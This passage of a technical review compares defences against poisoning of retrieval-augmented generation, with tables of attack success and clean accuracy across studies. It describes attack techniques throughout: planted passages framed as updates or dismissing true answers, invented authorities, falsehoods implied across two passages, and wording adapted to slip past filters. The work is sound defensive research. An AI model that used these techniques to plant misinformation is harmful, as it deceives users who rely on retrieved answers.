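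A single score for a whole passage doesn't separate one false sentence from the true ones around it. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores single facts instead. A language model first splits each passage into triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Mount Fuji / is / the highest mountain". A second model checks whether the subject and object exist and whether the relation between them holds, then gives the triple a score from 0 to 10. The system does this before any question arrives.

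When a question does arrive, ReliableRAG ranks the triples by

$$R = \alpha\,\Phi + (1-\alpha)\,\eta$$

where Φ is the triple's similarity to the question, η is its credibility and α sets the balance between them. Take α as 0.5 and rescale credibility to run from 0 to 1. A Fuji triple with a similarity of 0.82 and a credibility of 0.1 scores 0.46, while an Everest triple with 0.80 and 0.9 scores 0.85. On similarity alone, Fuji would have won. Starting from the top-ranked triples, a model builds chains of facts one link at a time, repeating the ranking at each step, until it has enough to answer.

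Jiang and colleagues tested both methods twice on three sets of questions that require several facts, first with ideal scores, set with knowledge of which passages were false, and then with scores assigned by a language model. The table shows the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that exactly matched the reference when one false passage was added per question. For ReliableRAG, it shows results from the version that did better with model-assigned scores.

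| Method | HotpotQA, ideal → model | 2WikiMultiHopQA, ideal → model | MuSiQue, ideal → model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrAM | 50.8% → 33.4% | 20.0% → 19.2% | 19.8% → 8.3% |
| ReliableRAG | 53.4% → 40.3% | 45.4% → 29.9% | 29.1% → 19.5% |
| Scores shown in the prompt | 48.4% → 38.5% | 30.7% → 23.4% | 20.1% → 15.3% |

Undefended RAG scored 19.3%, 12.5% and 3.3% on the three sets. Model-assigned scores therefore helped in every case, but much less than ideal scores did. On HotpotQA, the quality of the scores mattered more than how the system used them. Discarding passages with low model-assigned scores gave 38.6%, close to ReliableRAG's result and better than CrAM's. Some of ReliableRAG's larger lead on 2WikiMultiHopQA must come from building chains of facts, which helps with these questions even when no passage is false. Its 45.4% with ideal scores is nearly twice what undefended RAG achieved with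 no false passages.

One false passage among ten or twenty is also far from an even split. Jiang and colleagues added more false passages, and ReliableRAG's accuracy fell only slightly when the scores were ideal. This is expected because ideal scores already identify the false passages, so the system doesn't need them to be in the minority.

### Labels that the experimenters supplied

Labelling texts by credibility is widely reported to have cut attack success from 89.2% to 45.7%, but this figure has the same limitation. He (2026), for instance, cites it in a master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*. The figure comes from a short feasibility test in *GraphRAG under Fire*. The test added a sentence to every text in the MuSiQue collection, rating clean sources five out of five for trustworthiness and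 questionable ones three out of five.

The researchers knew which texts were false, so the test measured whether the model uses accurate labels and didn't show whether anyone could produce them. Even with accurate labels, the attack worked almost half the time. A rating of three out of five is mild, and a harsher one might have helped more. As He points out, the system still retrieves labelled text and may treat it as true.

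*Beyond Belief* (2026) found that models may act on information that they explicitly rate as untrustworthy. Warnings can also reduce trust in genuine information. Even an unrelated message lowered one Gemma model's credibility ratings by 0.19 for false items and 0.30 for genuine ones, which left the model less able to tell them apart.

### Who assigns credibility?

If a language model assigns the credibility scores, they may just reflect how well a passage matches what the model learned in training. ReliableRAG's evaluator can reject the claim that Albert Einstein was the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics because it learned the correct answer in training. It has no such advantage with a new product or an obscure supplement. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for human labels by estimating credibility from how well documents agree with one another. That brings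 back the original problem, because five planted passages can agree as well as five accurate ones.

Judging credibility from content has failed badly in at least one test. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) studied the stored memories an AI agent consults when it answers. Adding 360 false entries, 1.2% of the collection, reduced accuracy from 85% to 30%. A screening system that caught 83% of hidden instructions rejected none of the false entries.

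The alternative is to judge where a text came from. Search rank, which ReliabilityRAG uses to break ties, is a rough measure of this. An operator can also keep a list of approved documents, as He did for a system that answers questions about British building regulations. The filter removed every text from outside the list without judging its content, and accuracy did not measurably fall when there was no attack. This suits a closed collection with an official publisher, but an operator who searches the open web can't approve every page in advance.

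Even with a closed list, unlisted text can reach the model. When He left a genuine amendment off the list, accuracy didn't fall, but in 14 of 16 cases the amendment's wording had still reached the model through descriptions in the system's graph that carried no record of their source. Planted text reached the model the same way, so He recommends checking documents, including official amendments, before they enter the index. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, also treats the selection of outside sources as a security risk in its November 2026 guide, *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*.

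On the open web, attackers can imitate the signs of credibility. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* found that false signs of credibility misled search agents far more than attacks on search snippets or on the parts of a page that only machines read. Most of the models tested seemed to endorse something unfamiliar only when it appeared authoritative and sources appeared to agree on it. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) also found that planted text succeeds more often when it claims an institution's backing.

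A score based on the website rather than the text resists this kind of imitation, but it rates every passage on a site the same. A false sentence in a busy Reddit thread scores as high as the honest comments around it, and a false edit to Wikipedia gets Wikipedia's score until someone removes it.

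## How well do the defences hold against a single persuasive false passage?

When there is only one false passage, a filter has no second copy to compare it with. The passage can also give the model a reason to discount the accurate passages, such as a claim that they are out of date.

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) measured how much such reasons help an attacker. They planted one short passage per question and averaged the attack's success rate over six undefended models and three question sets. The rate was 53% when the passage only stated the wrong answer, 67% when it cited invented authorities for that answer, 74% when it presented the answer as an update, and 76% when it named the accepted answer and dismissed it as a mistake.

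### Two studies side by side

The six models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-flash. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested each with five defences, retrieving five passages per question. They used 100 questions from each set and kept only those that the system answered correctly before the attack.

*InceptionRAG*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, tested five filters, including the contradiction filter from ReliabilityRAG. The tests used one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with ten passages per question and two planted texts. Both teams were presenting new attacks, so neither was promoting any of the defences in the table.

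Each cell below gives two attack success rates. In the *DenialRAG* rows, the first is for passages that presented the falsehood as an update and the second is for passages that dismissed the accepted answer as a mistake, both averaged over the six models. In the *InceptionRAG* rows, the first is for falsehoods that the planted texts stated and the second is for falsehoods that they only implied.

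| Study | Defence | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DenialRAG*, one planted text, five passages | None | 75%, 78% | 78%, 79% | 69%, 71% |
| | Query paraphrasing | 70%, 66% | 79%, 79% | 62%, 56% |
| | InstructRAG | 39%, 46% | 50%, 51% | 37%, 42% |
| | TrustRAG | 61%, 42% | 66%, 55% | 57%, 35% |
| | RobustRAG | 15%, 14% | 32%, 31% | 13%, 10% |
| | AstuteRAG | 38%, 50% | 43%, 48% | 36%, 44% |
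| *InceptionRAG*, two planted texts, ten passages | None | 32%, 88% | 76%, 90% | 51%, 83% |
| | AV Filter | 17%, 72% | 49%, 75% | 37%, 60% |
| | FilterRAG | 3%, 41% | 12%, 15% | 37%, 57% |
| | ReliabilityRAG's filter | 20%, 57% | 65%, 79% | 50%, 76% |
| | RAGForensics | 9%, 48% | 13%, 51% | 8%, 54% |
| | RAGDefender | 1%, 29% | 13%, 24% | 7%, 42% |

RAGDefender's low rates in the second study don't show that it would beat RobustRAG against a single false passage, because that study planted two texts, which gave RAGDefender a pair to find. When Dekel and colleagues tested it with one false passage among five HotpotQA passages, it made results slightly worse.

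### Isolation makes persuasion less useful

RobustRAG's results hardly depended on what the false passage claimed, which is what isolation should achieve. The average success rate was 19% when the passage only stated the wrong answer, 19% when it cited authorities, 20% when it claimed an update and 18% when it dismissed the accepted answer. Without a defence, the rates differed by as much as 23 percentage points.

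The test conditions probably favoured RobustRAG, which needs honest passages that contain the answer. The test dropped questions that the system got wrong before the attack, and the remaining questions are more likely to have such passages. Zhurekbay and colleagues also don't report accuracy under attack, so a reply of "I don't know" would count as a success for the defence.

RobustRAG did worst on HotpotQA, where an honest passage often contains only part of the answer. The scoring may also have raised the attack success rate there. It counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the reply, which can happen without an attack. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, 19% of Mistral 7B's HotpotQA replies contained the attacker's answer before anyone planted a passage, compared with 5% on NQ.

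ReliabilityRAG's filter also relies on an honest majority, but it helped little in the *InceptionRAG* tests. Even in a set of ten passages, two planted texts that agree can match or outnumber the honest ones that answer the question. The version in those tests also appears to have compared whole passages instead of the short answers that Shen and colleagues used.

The AV Filter relies on one passage drawing far more attention than the rest, but two planted texts can share that attention. The filter cut the success rate of stated falsehoods by about half on NQ and by less on the other datasets. For implied falsehoods, the rate fell by only 15 to 23 percentage points and stayed at 60% or higher.

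### Filters that need a pair or a quirk

TrustRAG's first stage looks for planted texts that resemble one another, so it can do little against a single one. Kumar and Sahaym provide evidence that such filters rely on this resemblance. They ran the released code for TrustRAG's first stage and for RAGDefender on ten passages, five of them planted. TrustRAG's first stage removed 99.6% of the planted passages and RAGDefender removed 88%. After Kumar and Sahaym deleted the copy of the question that opened each planted passage, the filters still removed 98% and 83%, because the five passages still resembled each other.

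FilterRAG depends more directly on wording, because it counts words from the question and a draft answer. It worked well on NQ and HotpotQA but poorly on MS MARCO. MS MARCO's passages come from the web and are often short and direct, so genuine ones may more closely resemble planted ones.

Query paraphrasing rewrites the question before searching, so that a false passage written for the original wording might no longer match. It barely helped, because the new question has the same subject and the false passage is still relevant.

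Detectors that look for unusual gaps or spread in the search scores, and make the system decline to answer when they find them, work better against one planted passage than against several. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, with one planted passage on HotpotQA, two such detectors stopped 59 of the 60 replies that contained the attacker's answer, at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. On NQ they stopped 32 and 36 of 64. With five planted passages they stopped none of 96 on HotpotQA and one of 92 on NQ.

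A single planted passage may score well above its neighbours, while five similar ones all score highly and leave no gap between them. This gap may depend on how the PoisonedRAG texts were made, since they repeat the question, which raises their scores. The detectors might miss a passage that ranks near the top without scoring well above the others.

### Whether the model uses what it knows

AstuteRAG and the second stage of TrustRAG both compare the passages with the model's memory. When the false passage claimed an update, AstuteRAG cut the passage's average success rate from 84% to 6% with GPT-5.2, but only from 77% to 65% with GPT-5-mini and from 52% to 49% with DeepSeek-V4-flash.

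Differences in knowledge don't fully explain this, because AstuteRAG worked much better with the older GPT-4o-mini, cutting the rate from 80% to 29%. Some models may generate the right answer from memory and still follow the retrieved text, but Zhurekbay and colleagues don't test this.

They do suggest that a model's memory is a weaker defence against a claimed update, because it can't show that nothing has changed since training. TrustRAG's results fit this explanation, with average attack success of 61% for updates and 44% for dismissals. But on the same questions, GPT-5.2 rejected nearly all the updates with AstuteRAG and followed 72% of them with TrustRAG. The model had enough knowledge to resist, so the difference must come from how each method used that knowledge or how the replies were scored.

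InstructRAG prompts the model to judge the passages critically, and the newer models did this better. For passages that dismissed the accepted answer, InstructRAG reduced the attack success rate from 69% to 22% with GPT-5.2, but only from 90% to 87% with Mistral 7B. A simpler warning can do harm. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, telling Llama 3 8B to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the share of answers that endorsed the falsehood from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on NQ.

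### Mentioning a falsehood and believing it

TrustRAG looks weak in the *DenialRAG* results partly because of the scoring, which uses string matching. A reply that mentions Fuji counts as a successful attack even if it rejects Fuji. TrustRAG makes such replies more likely because it has the model compare conflicting information.

*Prevented is Not Protected* shows how much the scoring method can matter. It scored the same replies in two ways, by string match and by asking another model whether each reply endorsed the falsehood. The tests used Llama 3 8B, with five retrieved passages and one planted passage per question, and 100 questions per set.

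| Question set and defence | Contained the attacker's answer | Endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, none | 60 | 35 |
| HotpotQA, TrustRAG | 60 | 11 |
| NQ, none | 64 | 42 |
| NQ, RobustRAG (keywords) | 42 | 20 |
| NQ, TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |

Measured by endorsement, TrustRAG was the best defence on both HotpotQA and NQ, but measured by string match it had no effect on HotpotQA and did slightly worse than RobustRAG on NQ. A manual check supports the endorsement result. TrustRAG appeared to introduce the attacker's answer on 20 HotpotQA questions, but in 14 of these the reply only mentioned the answer while questioning or rejecting the evidence for it.

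The judging model gave no clear verdict on some answers, including about ten of TrustRAG's on HotpotQA. When it gave one, its verdict matched that of human reviewers in 64 of 69 cases.

These results conflict with the *DenialRAG* ranking, in which RobustRAG came first by a wide margin. On HotpotQA, keyword aggregation made no difference to the string-match count, and among 79 questions with clear verdicts, 38% of its answers endorsed the falsehood, compared with 11% for TrustRAG. The aggregation rule may be one reason for the conflict. Keyword aggregation keeps a lone false answer when few honest passages contain an answer, whereas Zhurekbay and colleagues describe their version of RobustRAG as a vote among groups. The planted passages also differed. Those in *Prevented is Not Protected* contained the wrong answer but no argument for it. No study has measured how often answers endorse the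 false claims in the persuasive passages, so it isn't clear which defence handles them best.

### Three layers with a shared weakness

If each defence has its own weakness, combining several might cover them all. *TriShieldRAG* tests this idea with three layers:

1. A word-level filter screens each text before it enters the collection, mainly by looking for a copy of the question.
2. A trust score ranks the retrieved passages, partly by how much of their wording they share with the others.
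3. Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 answer from the same passages and vote. If they disagree, the system drops the least trusted passage and tries once more.

The first layer provided almost all the protection. Each PoisonedRAG text received a suspicion score of exactly 0.5, the lowest score that the filter blocks, entirely because it repeated the question. Once the researchers left out the question and gave the texts ordinary titles, all 500 passed the filter. On NQ, this adapted attack succeeded 62% of the time, slightly more often than without a defence. On HotpotQA, the rates were 85% with the defence and 86% without it.

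The second layer failed because the planted texts had more words in common than the honest ones did. Planted texts began to outrank honest ones once they made up about 21% of the passages on NQ, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO. The designers had expected the layer to work as long as planted texts were less than half of the passages.

The third layer had no independent evidence, since all three models read the same passages. When all five passages were planted, the models gave the attacker's answer 99% of the time, and their average agreement was 0.96. When none were planted, agreement was 0.94, so an operator couldn't use agreement among the models to detect the attack.

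*TriShieldRAG* attributes the extra failures on NQ to the retry step, which it says discards honest passages with a low trust score. Its own controlled test doesn't support this. With two to four planted passages out of five, the retry step discarded an honest passage on only one of 300 questions.

With one planted passage among five, the attack succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 2% when there was none. The planted passages only stated the wrong answer. The test includes no result for a single planted passage without the defences, so it doesn't show how much the layers helped.

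### Falsehoods that no passage states

Two passages can together imply a wrong answer that neither states. In one example from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, the question is which country won the 2018 World Cup. One planted passage says that Argentina won a different tournament, and another says that the same country won both that tournament and the World Cup. A model that combines them concludes that Argentina won the World Cup.

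If a falsehood is only implied, a filter that checks passages separately may find no wrong answer to reject. RAGForensics, which asks a language model to identify harmful passages, limited the success rate of stated falsehoods to between 8% and 13%, but implied ones succeeded about half the time. RAGDefender did best on NQ and MS MARCO, probably because the two planted texts still resembled each other.

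The table exaggerates the advantage of implication, however. The texts that implied falsehoods also contained wording that the researchers had tuned against the target model to make the texts seem authoritative, while the stated falsehoods did not. The researchers could try up to 25 versions per question. Without the tuned wording, implied falsehoods succeeded 42% of the time on NQ, 66% on HotpotQA and 40% on MS MARCO, compared with 32%, 76% and 51% for stated ones. Implication by itself therefore helped only on NQ.

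Isolation is a natural defence here because neither passage answers the question alone. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested a version that answers from each passage separately and takes a majority vote. It reduced attack success on every question set but also prevented the model from combining honest passages.

They also report that larger models are more vulnerable. On NQ, the attack succeeds 88% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46% against Llama 2 7B. They attribute this to the larger models' better reasoning across passages.

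By contrast, *Prevented is Not Protected* found that the larger of two models was misled less often. Its planted passages were meant to mislead only in combination with a genuine passage already in the collection. Out of 311 HotpotQA questions, Llama 3 8B gave the attacker's answer on 27, but only seven of those needed both passages. Llama 3.1 70B gave it on 18, none of which needed both. The two studies used different kinds of text, so they don't settle whether stronger reasoning makes a model easier to mislead.

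### Larger collections and newer models

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) covers 13 attacks and seven defences. It found that every attack became less effective when the collection contained more text relevant to the question. The attack that presents a falsehood as an update held up best.

Retrieving more passages didn't have the same effect in the *DenialRAG* tests. When the false passage dismissed the accepted answer, its success rate on NQ with Mistral 7B was 89% with five retrieved passages and 93% with twenty. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell only from 88% to 83%. This test always included the false passage among those retrieved, but in a larger collection, relevant honest texts can also keep it out of the results.

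Most of the evidence on defences comes from older or smaller models. *DenialRAG* is the main exception. It reports results with defences for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-flash, but not for GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model it tested. Without a defence, GPT-5.5 followed false updates 76% of the time on NQ, 91% on HotpotQA and 69% on MS MARCO. The other three kinds of false passage succeeded between 29% and 47% of the time. A newer model may therefore resist a plain falsehood fairly well and still accept the claim that its knowledge is out of date.

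The question sets also favour defences that use the model's memory, because most of the answers were settled long before these models were trained. GPT-5.2 might reject false updates less reliably on questions whose answers change.

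## What do these defences cost when the documents are honest?

Most user questions probably involve no planted passage, but a defence runs on all of them. It may discard useful text, stop the model from combining facts, or make the user wait longer.

### Accuracy without an attack

Zhou and colleagues found the largest losses. Each cell below shows clean accuracy on HotpotQA, NQ and MS MARCO, in that order.

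| Method | Mistral Nemo 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 57%, 70%, 70% | 38%, 70%, 75% | 64%, 76%, 80% |
| Undefended RAG | 78%, 69%, 82% | 71%, 71%, 79% | 82%, 76%, 81% |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 54%, 57%, 72% | 54%, 61%, 72% | 54%, 45%, 56% |
| TrustRAG, first stage only | 74%, 66%, 79% | 70%, 65%, 81% | 76%, 76%, 77% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 78%, 69%, 82% | 74%, 82%, 85% | 84%, 84%, 89% |

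RobustRAG scores 54% on HotpotQA with all three models, and TrustRAG's scores with Mistral are identical to those of undefended RAG, so Zhou and colleagues may have copied some figures by mistake.

With RobustRAG, GPT-4o lost 25 to 31 percentage points. In seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the model did worse with RobustRAG than with no retrieval. The likely reason is RobustRAG's last step, in which the model has to answer from a list of keywords. If the list is empty or unhelpful, the model may decline to answer a question it could have answered from memory.

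Xiang and colleagues found much smaller losses in their own tests. In the 2024 version, RobustRAG usually lowered accuracy on questions by less than five points and never by more than 11. In the later version, which keeps more keywords, keyword aggregation caused almost no loss. With Llama 2 7B, its accuracy was 64% on RealtimeQA and 56% on NQ, compared with 61% and 57% for undefended RAG.

Choudhary and colleagues tested keyword aggregation on five models and found that it lowered accuracy by an average of about ten points on RealtimeQA and six on NQ. Their own AV Filter lowered accuracy by about five and four points, respectively, when it counted all tokens. With GPT-4o, the AV Filter reduced accuracy more than keyword aggregation did, perhaps because a different model had to calculate the attention scores. Keyword aggregation lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on NQ from 61.2% to 60.4%, whereas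 Zhou and colleagues measured a fall from 76% to 45%.

Part of this difference may come from the number and source of the passages. Choudhary and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues used ten results from Google Search, while Zhou and colleagues normally retrieved five passages from a fixed collection. Shen and colleagues found that 31% of Google's results for NQ contained the answer. If each passage independently had that chance of containing it, a set of five would lack the answer for 16% of questions, and a set of ten would lack it for 2%.

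The questions differed too. Without retrieval, Xiang and colleagues' Mistral 7B correctly answered only 8% of the RealtimeQA questions and 30% of the NQ questions, so it relied on the passages, and RobustRAG preserved most of their benefit. GPT-4o correctly answered 76% of Zhou and colleagues' NQ questions with or without retrieval. It could ignore unhelpful passages and answer from memory, but a prompt built around keywords may discourage that.

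TrustRAG's higher scores also depend on the model's memory. Its first stage alone usually lowered accuracy, by up to six points, because it deleted honest text. With no attack, this stage kept 82% of passages on HotpotQA and 71% on MS MARCO. With Llama and GPT-4o, the second stage raised accuracy by more than the first had lowered it, but it would probably help less on questions about recent events.

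Whether a loss is worth accepting depends partly on how common attacks are. With Llama on NQ, undefended RAG was right 71% of the time without an attack and 26% with one planted passage. RobustRAG was right 61% and 51% of the time. If a share p of questions is under attack, the two give equally many correct answers when

$$71 - 45p = 61 - 10p$$

which makes p about 29%. Below that level, RobustRAG lowers the total number of correct answers. An operator might still choose it, since a planted answer about medicine can do more harm than several replies of "I don't know".

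### When each passage holds half the answer

Suppose a user asks, "What is the capital of the country with Africa's highest mountain?" One passage places Kilimanjaro, Africa's highest mountain, in Tanzania. Another gives Dodoma as Tanzania's capital. A model that reads both can answer the question.

If the model reads the two passages separately, it can answer at most "the capital of Tanzania" from the first, and it answers "I don't know" from the second because that passage doesn't mention a mountain. RobustRAG's keyword list then contains "Tanzania" or nothing, and the model has to supply "Dodoma" from memory. Decoding aggregation has the same weakness, because it calculates each set of probabilities from a single passage.

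Zhou and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. RobustRAG lost 24 points on HotpotQA with Mistral and 17 with Llama, compared with 7 to 12 on the other two datasets. With GPT-4o, it lost about as much on single-step questions as on HotpotQA, so those losses must have had another cause.

Grouping passages helps only if both halves land in the same group. RobustRAG groups passages ranked next to each other in the search results. If the two halves are at random positions among ten passages, they share a group of two 11% of the time and a group of five 44% of the time. But with groups of five, one false passage can corrupt half of the group answers. Larger groups can also help with simpler questions. With Mistral 7B on RealtimeQA, decoding aggregation lost seven points with single passages and none with groups of three, though Xiang and colleagues could then certify fewer answers.

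Filters such as TrustRAG and the AV Filter let the model read the surviving passages together, so it can combine the two halves of the evidence for a two-step question if both survive. If TrustRAG's first stage keeps each half 82% of the time, its average on HotpotQA, it will keep both between 64% and 82% of the time. The AV Filter needs at least two honest passages that support the right answer, but a two-step question may have only one passage for each half.

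ReliabilityRAG also has the model read the surviving passages together, but it first drops every passage that yields "I don't know", so it would discard the Dodoma passage before looking for contradictions. SDAG blocks attention between passages but discards none of them, so the model can still use both halves when it writes the answer.

Another solution is to split the question into steps. Xiang and colleagues originally gave this as a reason to test only single-step questions, and the later version of their paper lists it as future work. The system would first ask which country has Africa's highest mountain, then run a new search for the capital of Tanzania. A model would have to write the right sub-questions, and each search would have to return enough honest passages containing the answer.

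The second step can't correct a mistake in the first. If the first step wrongly answers "Kenya", the second search may return ten honest passages that all name Nairobi, and RobustRAG will report Nairobi with no indication that the first answer was wrong. If each step is right 80% of the time and mistakes are independent, the final answer is right 64% of the time. An attacker also has two searches to target instead of one.

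### When honest passages disagree

A question can have more than one right answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* gives the example of Michael Jordan's year of birth, which is 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. A good reply gives both years and says which person each belongs to.

Suppose three passages give the year 1963, one gives 1956 because it describes another person, and one gives a false year, 1998. A majority vote returns only 1963. With five answers, RobustRAG's keyword threshold is 1.5 at α = 0.3, which removes both 1956 and 1998. At α = 0.2 the threshold is 1, which keeps both. No threshold can separate them, because each appears once. Bare years leave out whom each passage describes, so a contradiction filter that compares only years would also treat 1963 and 1956 as incompatible.

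The paper introduces RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 questions of this kind. Each has one to three right answers, and one to three passages support each answer. The researchers added up to two false passages per question, made by replacing a right answer with a wrong one, and up to two irrelevant or poor-quality passages. The average question has 5.5 passages, of which 3.8 support a right answer. A reply counts as correct only if it gives every right answer and none of the false ones.

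The paper also proposes a method called MADAM-RAG, in which several copies of a model debate:

1. Each copy, called an agent, reads one passage and answers the question from it.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
3. Each agent reads this explanation, looks at its own passage again, and keeps or revises its answer.
4. The aggregator combines the new answers. The debate ends after three rounds, or earlier if no agent changes its answer.

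In the example, the aggregator can detect that two agents' answers refer to different people and keep both years. It can reject 1998 if the passage giving that year is clearly about the basketball player and conflicts with better evidence.

The researchers also used AmbigDocs, whose questions have several right answers, and FaithEval, whose questions have one right answer and conflicting passages. Each cell shows accuracy for Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o-mini, in that order.

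| Method | AmbigDocs | FaithEval | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended RAG | 54.2%, 41.2%, 51.5% | 27.3%, 38.5%, 21.0% | 32.6%, 20.6%, 25.0% |
| AstuteRAG | 46.8%, 39.8%, 15.0% | 37.1%, 44.6%, 34.0% | 31.8%, 20.8%, 13.0% |
| MADAM-RAG | 58.2%, 52.7%, 63.0% | 43.1%, 57.7%, 38.5% | 34.4%, 26.4%, 28.0% |

AmbigDocs comes closest to measuring how much a defence reduces accuracy when passages disagree but none contains misinformation. AstuteRAG picks a single answer, which helps on FaithEval but can discard a second correct answer. With GPT-4o-mini, AstuteRAG cut accuracy on AmbigDocs from 51.5% to 15.0%. MADAM-RAG did better than undefended RAG in every case, but by only two to six points on RAMDocs. It scored five points below the 39.6% that Zhou and colleagues reported for TrustRAG with the same Llama model.

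Most of MADAM-RAG's benefit seems to come from the aggregator, not from repeated debate. With Llama on FaithEval, the aggregator added 19 points, while going from one round of debate to three added 5.3.

Even undefended RAG tends to leave out the less common answer. In a test with two right answers and no false passages, its accuracy fell by up to eight points as the number of passages for one answer rose from one to three. MADAM-RAG's accuracy changed less, because one agent continued to represent the other answer. However, its agents are isolated only in the first round. In later rounds, a false passage can influence the other agents through the aggregator's explanation, so RobustRAG's proofs don't apply to MADAM-RAG.

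### One new page against nine old ones

Suppose a town elected a new mayor yesterday. One retrieved page names the winner, Lee, and nine older pages name her predecessor, Brown. All ten are honest, and the older nine were correct when written.

A vote favours Brown nine to one, so a system that reported its margin would seem especially reliable. Both versions of RobustRAG's keyword method would drop "Lee" because only one answer contains it. ReliabilityRAG would keep the nine Brown pages because they form the largest group without contradictions. It would do this even if the Lee page ranked first, because it uses rank only to break ties.

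With clustering, the result depends on how the old pages are worded. If they all repeat the same official biography, TrustRAG may classify them as planted text and delete them, leaving the correct Lee page. But if the Lee page is the same biography with a new name, TrustRAG may delete it too. If the old pages share little wording, TrustRAG keeps all ten and compares them with the model's memory, which will also favour Brown because the model's training ended before the election.

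The AV Filter can turn a right answer into a wrong one. An undefended model might use the dates and answer "Lee", relying mostly on one page. If that page draws far more attention than the others, the filter removes it, and the model answers "Brown". If the model had answered "Brown" from the start, its attention would probably have been spread over nine pages, and the filter would not have changed the wrong answer.

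Publication dates would settle the matter if the system could trust them. Xiang and colleagues ignore dates and search rank because attackers can manipulate both. A company that searches its own files may have reliable dates, but a system that searches the open web often has only the date printed on the page.

### Running time

Zhou and colleagues also timed the defences with Llama 3.1 8B. The ranges cover the three datasets.

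| Method | Model calls per question | Running time compared with undefended RAG |
|---|---|---|
| InstructRAG | 1 | 1.4 to 3.4 times |
| AstuteRAG | 3 | 1.7 to 2.0 times |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 3 | 2.1 to 2.3 times |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 11 | 11.2 to 12.1 times |

RobustRAG's running time grew almost in proportion to the number of calls, which suggests that Zhou and colleagues ran the calls one after another. Because no passage's answer depends on any other, the model can answer from all ten passages at once if there is enough computing capacity, and only the final call has to wait for the others. Xiang and colleagues measured delays of 1.6 to 3.7 times for RobustRAG with voting or keywords, and 1.2 to 2.9 times with decoding aggregation, using ten passages and one graphics processor.

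Other defences have more steps that must happen in order. TrustRAG can generate text from the model's own knowledge while the search is running, but it must finish that text before comparing the passages, and finish the comparison before answering. The AV Filter must recalculate its scores after each passage it removes. MADAM-RAG's agents can work at the same time within a round, but each new round depends on the last. For an average RAMDocs question, three rounds take about 20 calls.

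Running calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Suppose the instructions and question take 200 tokens and each of ten passages takes 130. Undefended RAG processes 1,500 tokens, while ten separate calls process 3,300, or 2.2 times as many. If the prompt also includes 1,000 tokens of worked examples, the totals are 2,500 and 13,300, because every call repeats the examples. Xiang and colleagues suggest training the model to work without examples, or processing the shared part of the prompt once and reusing the result.
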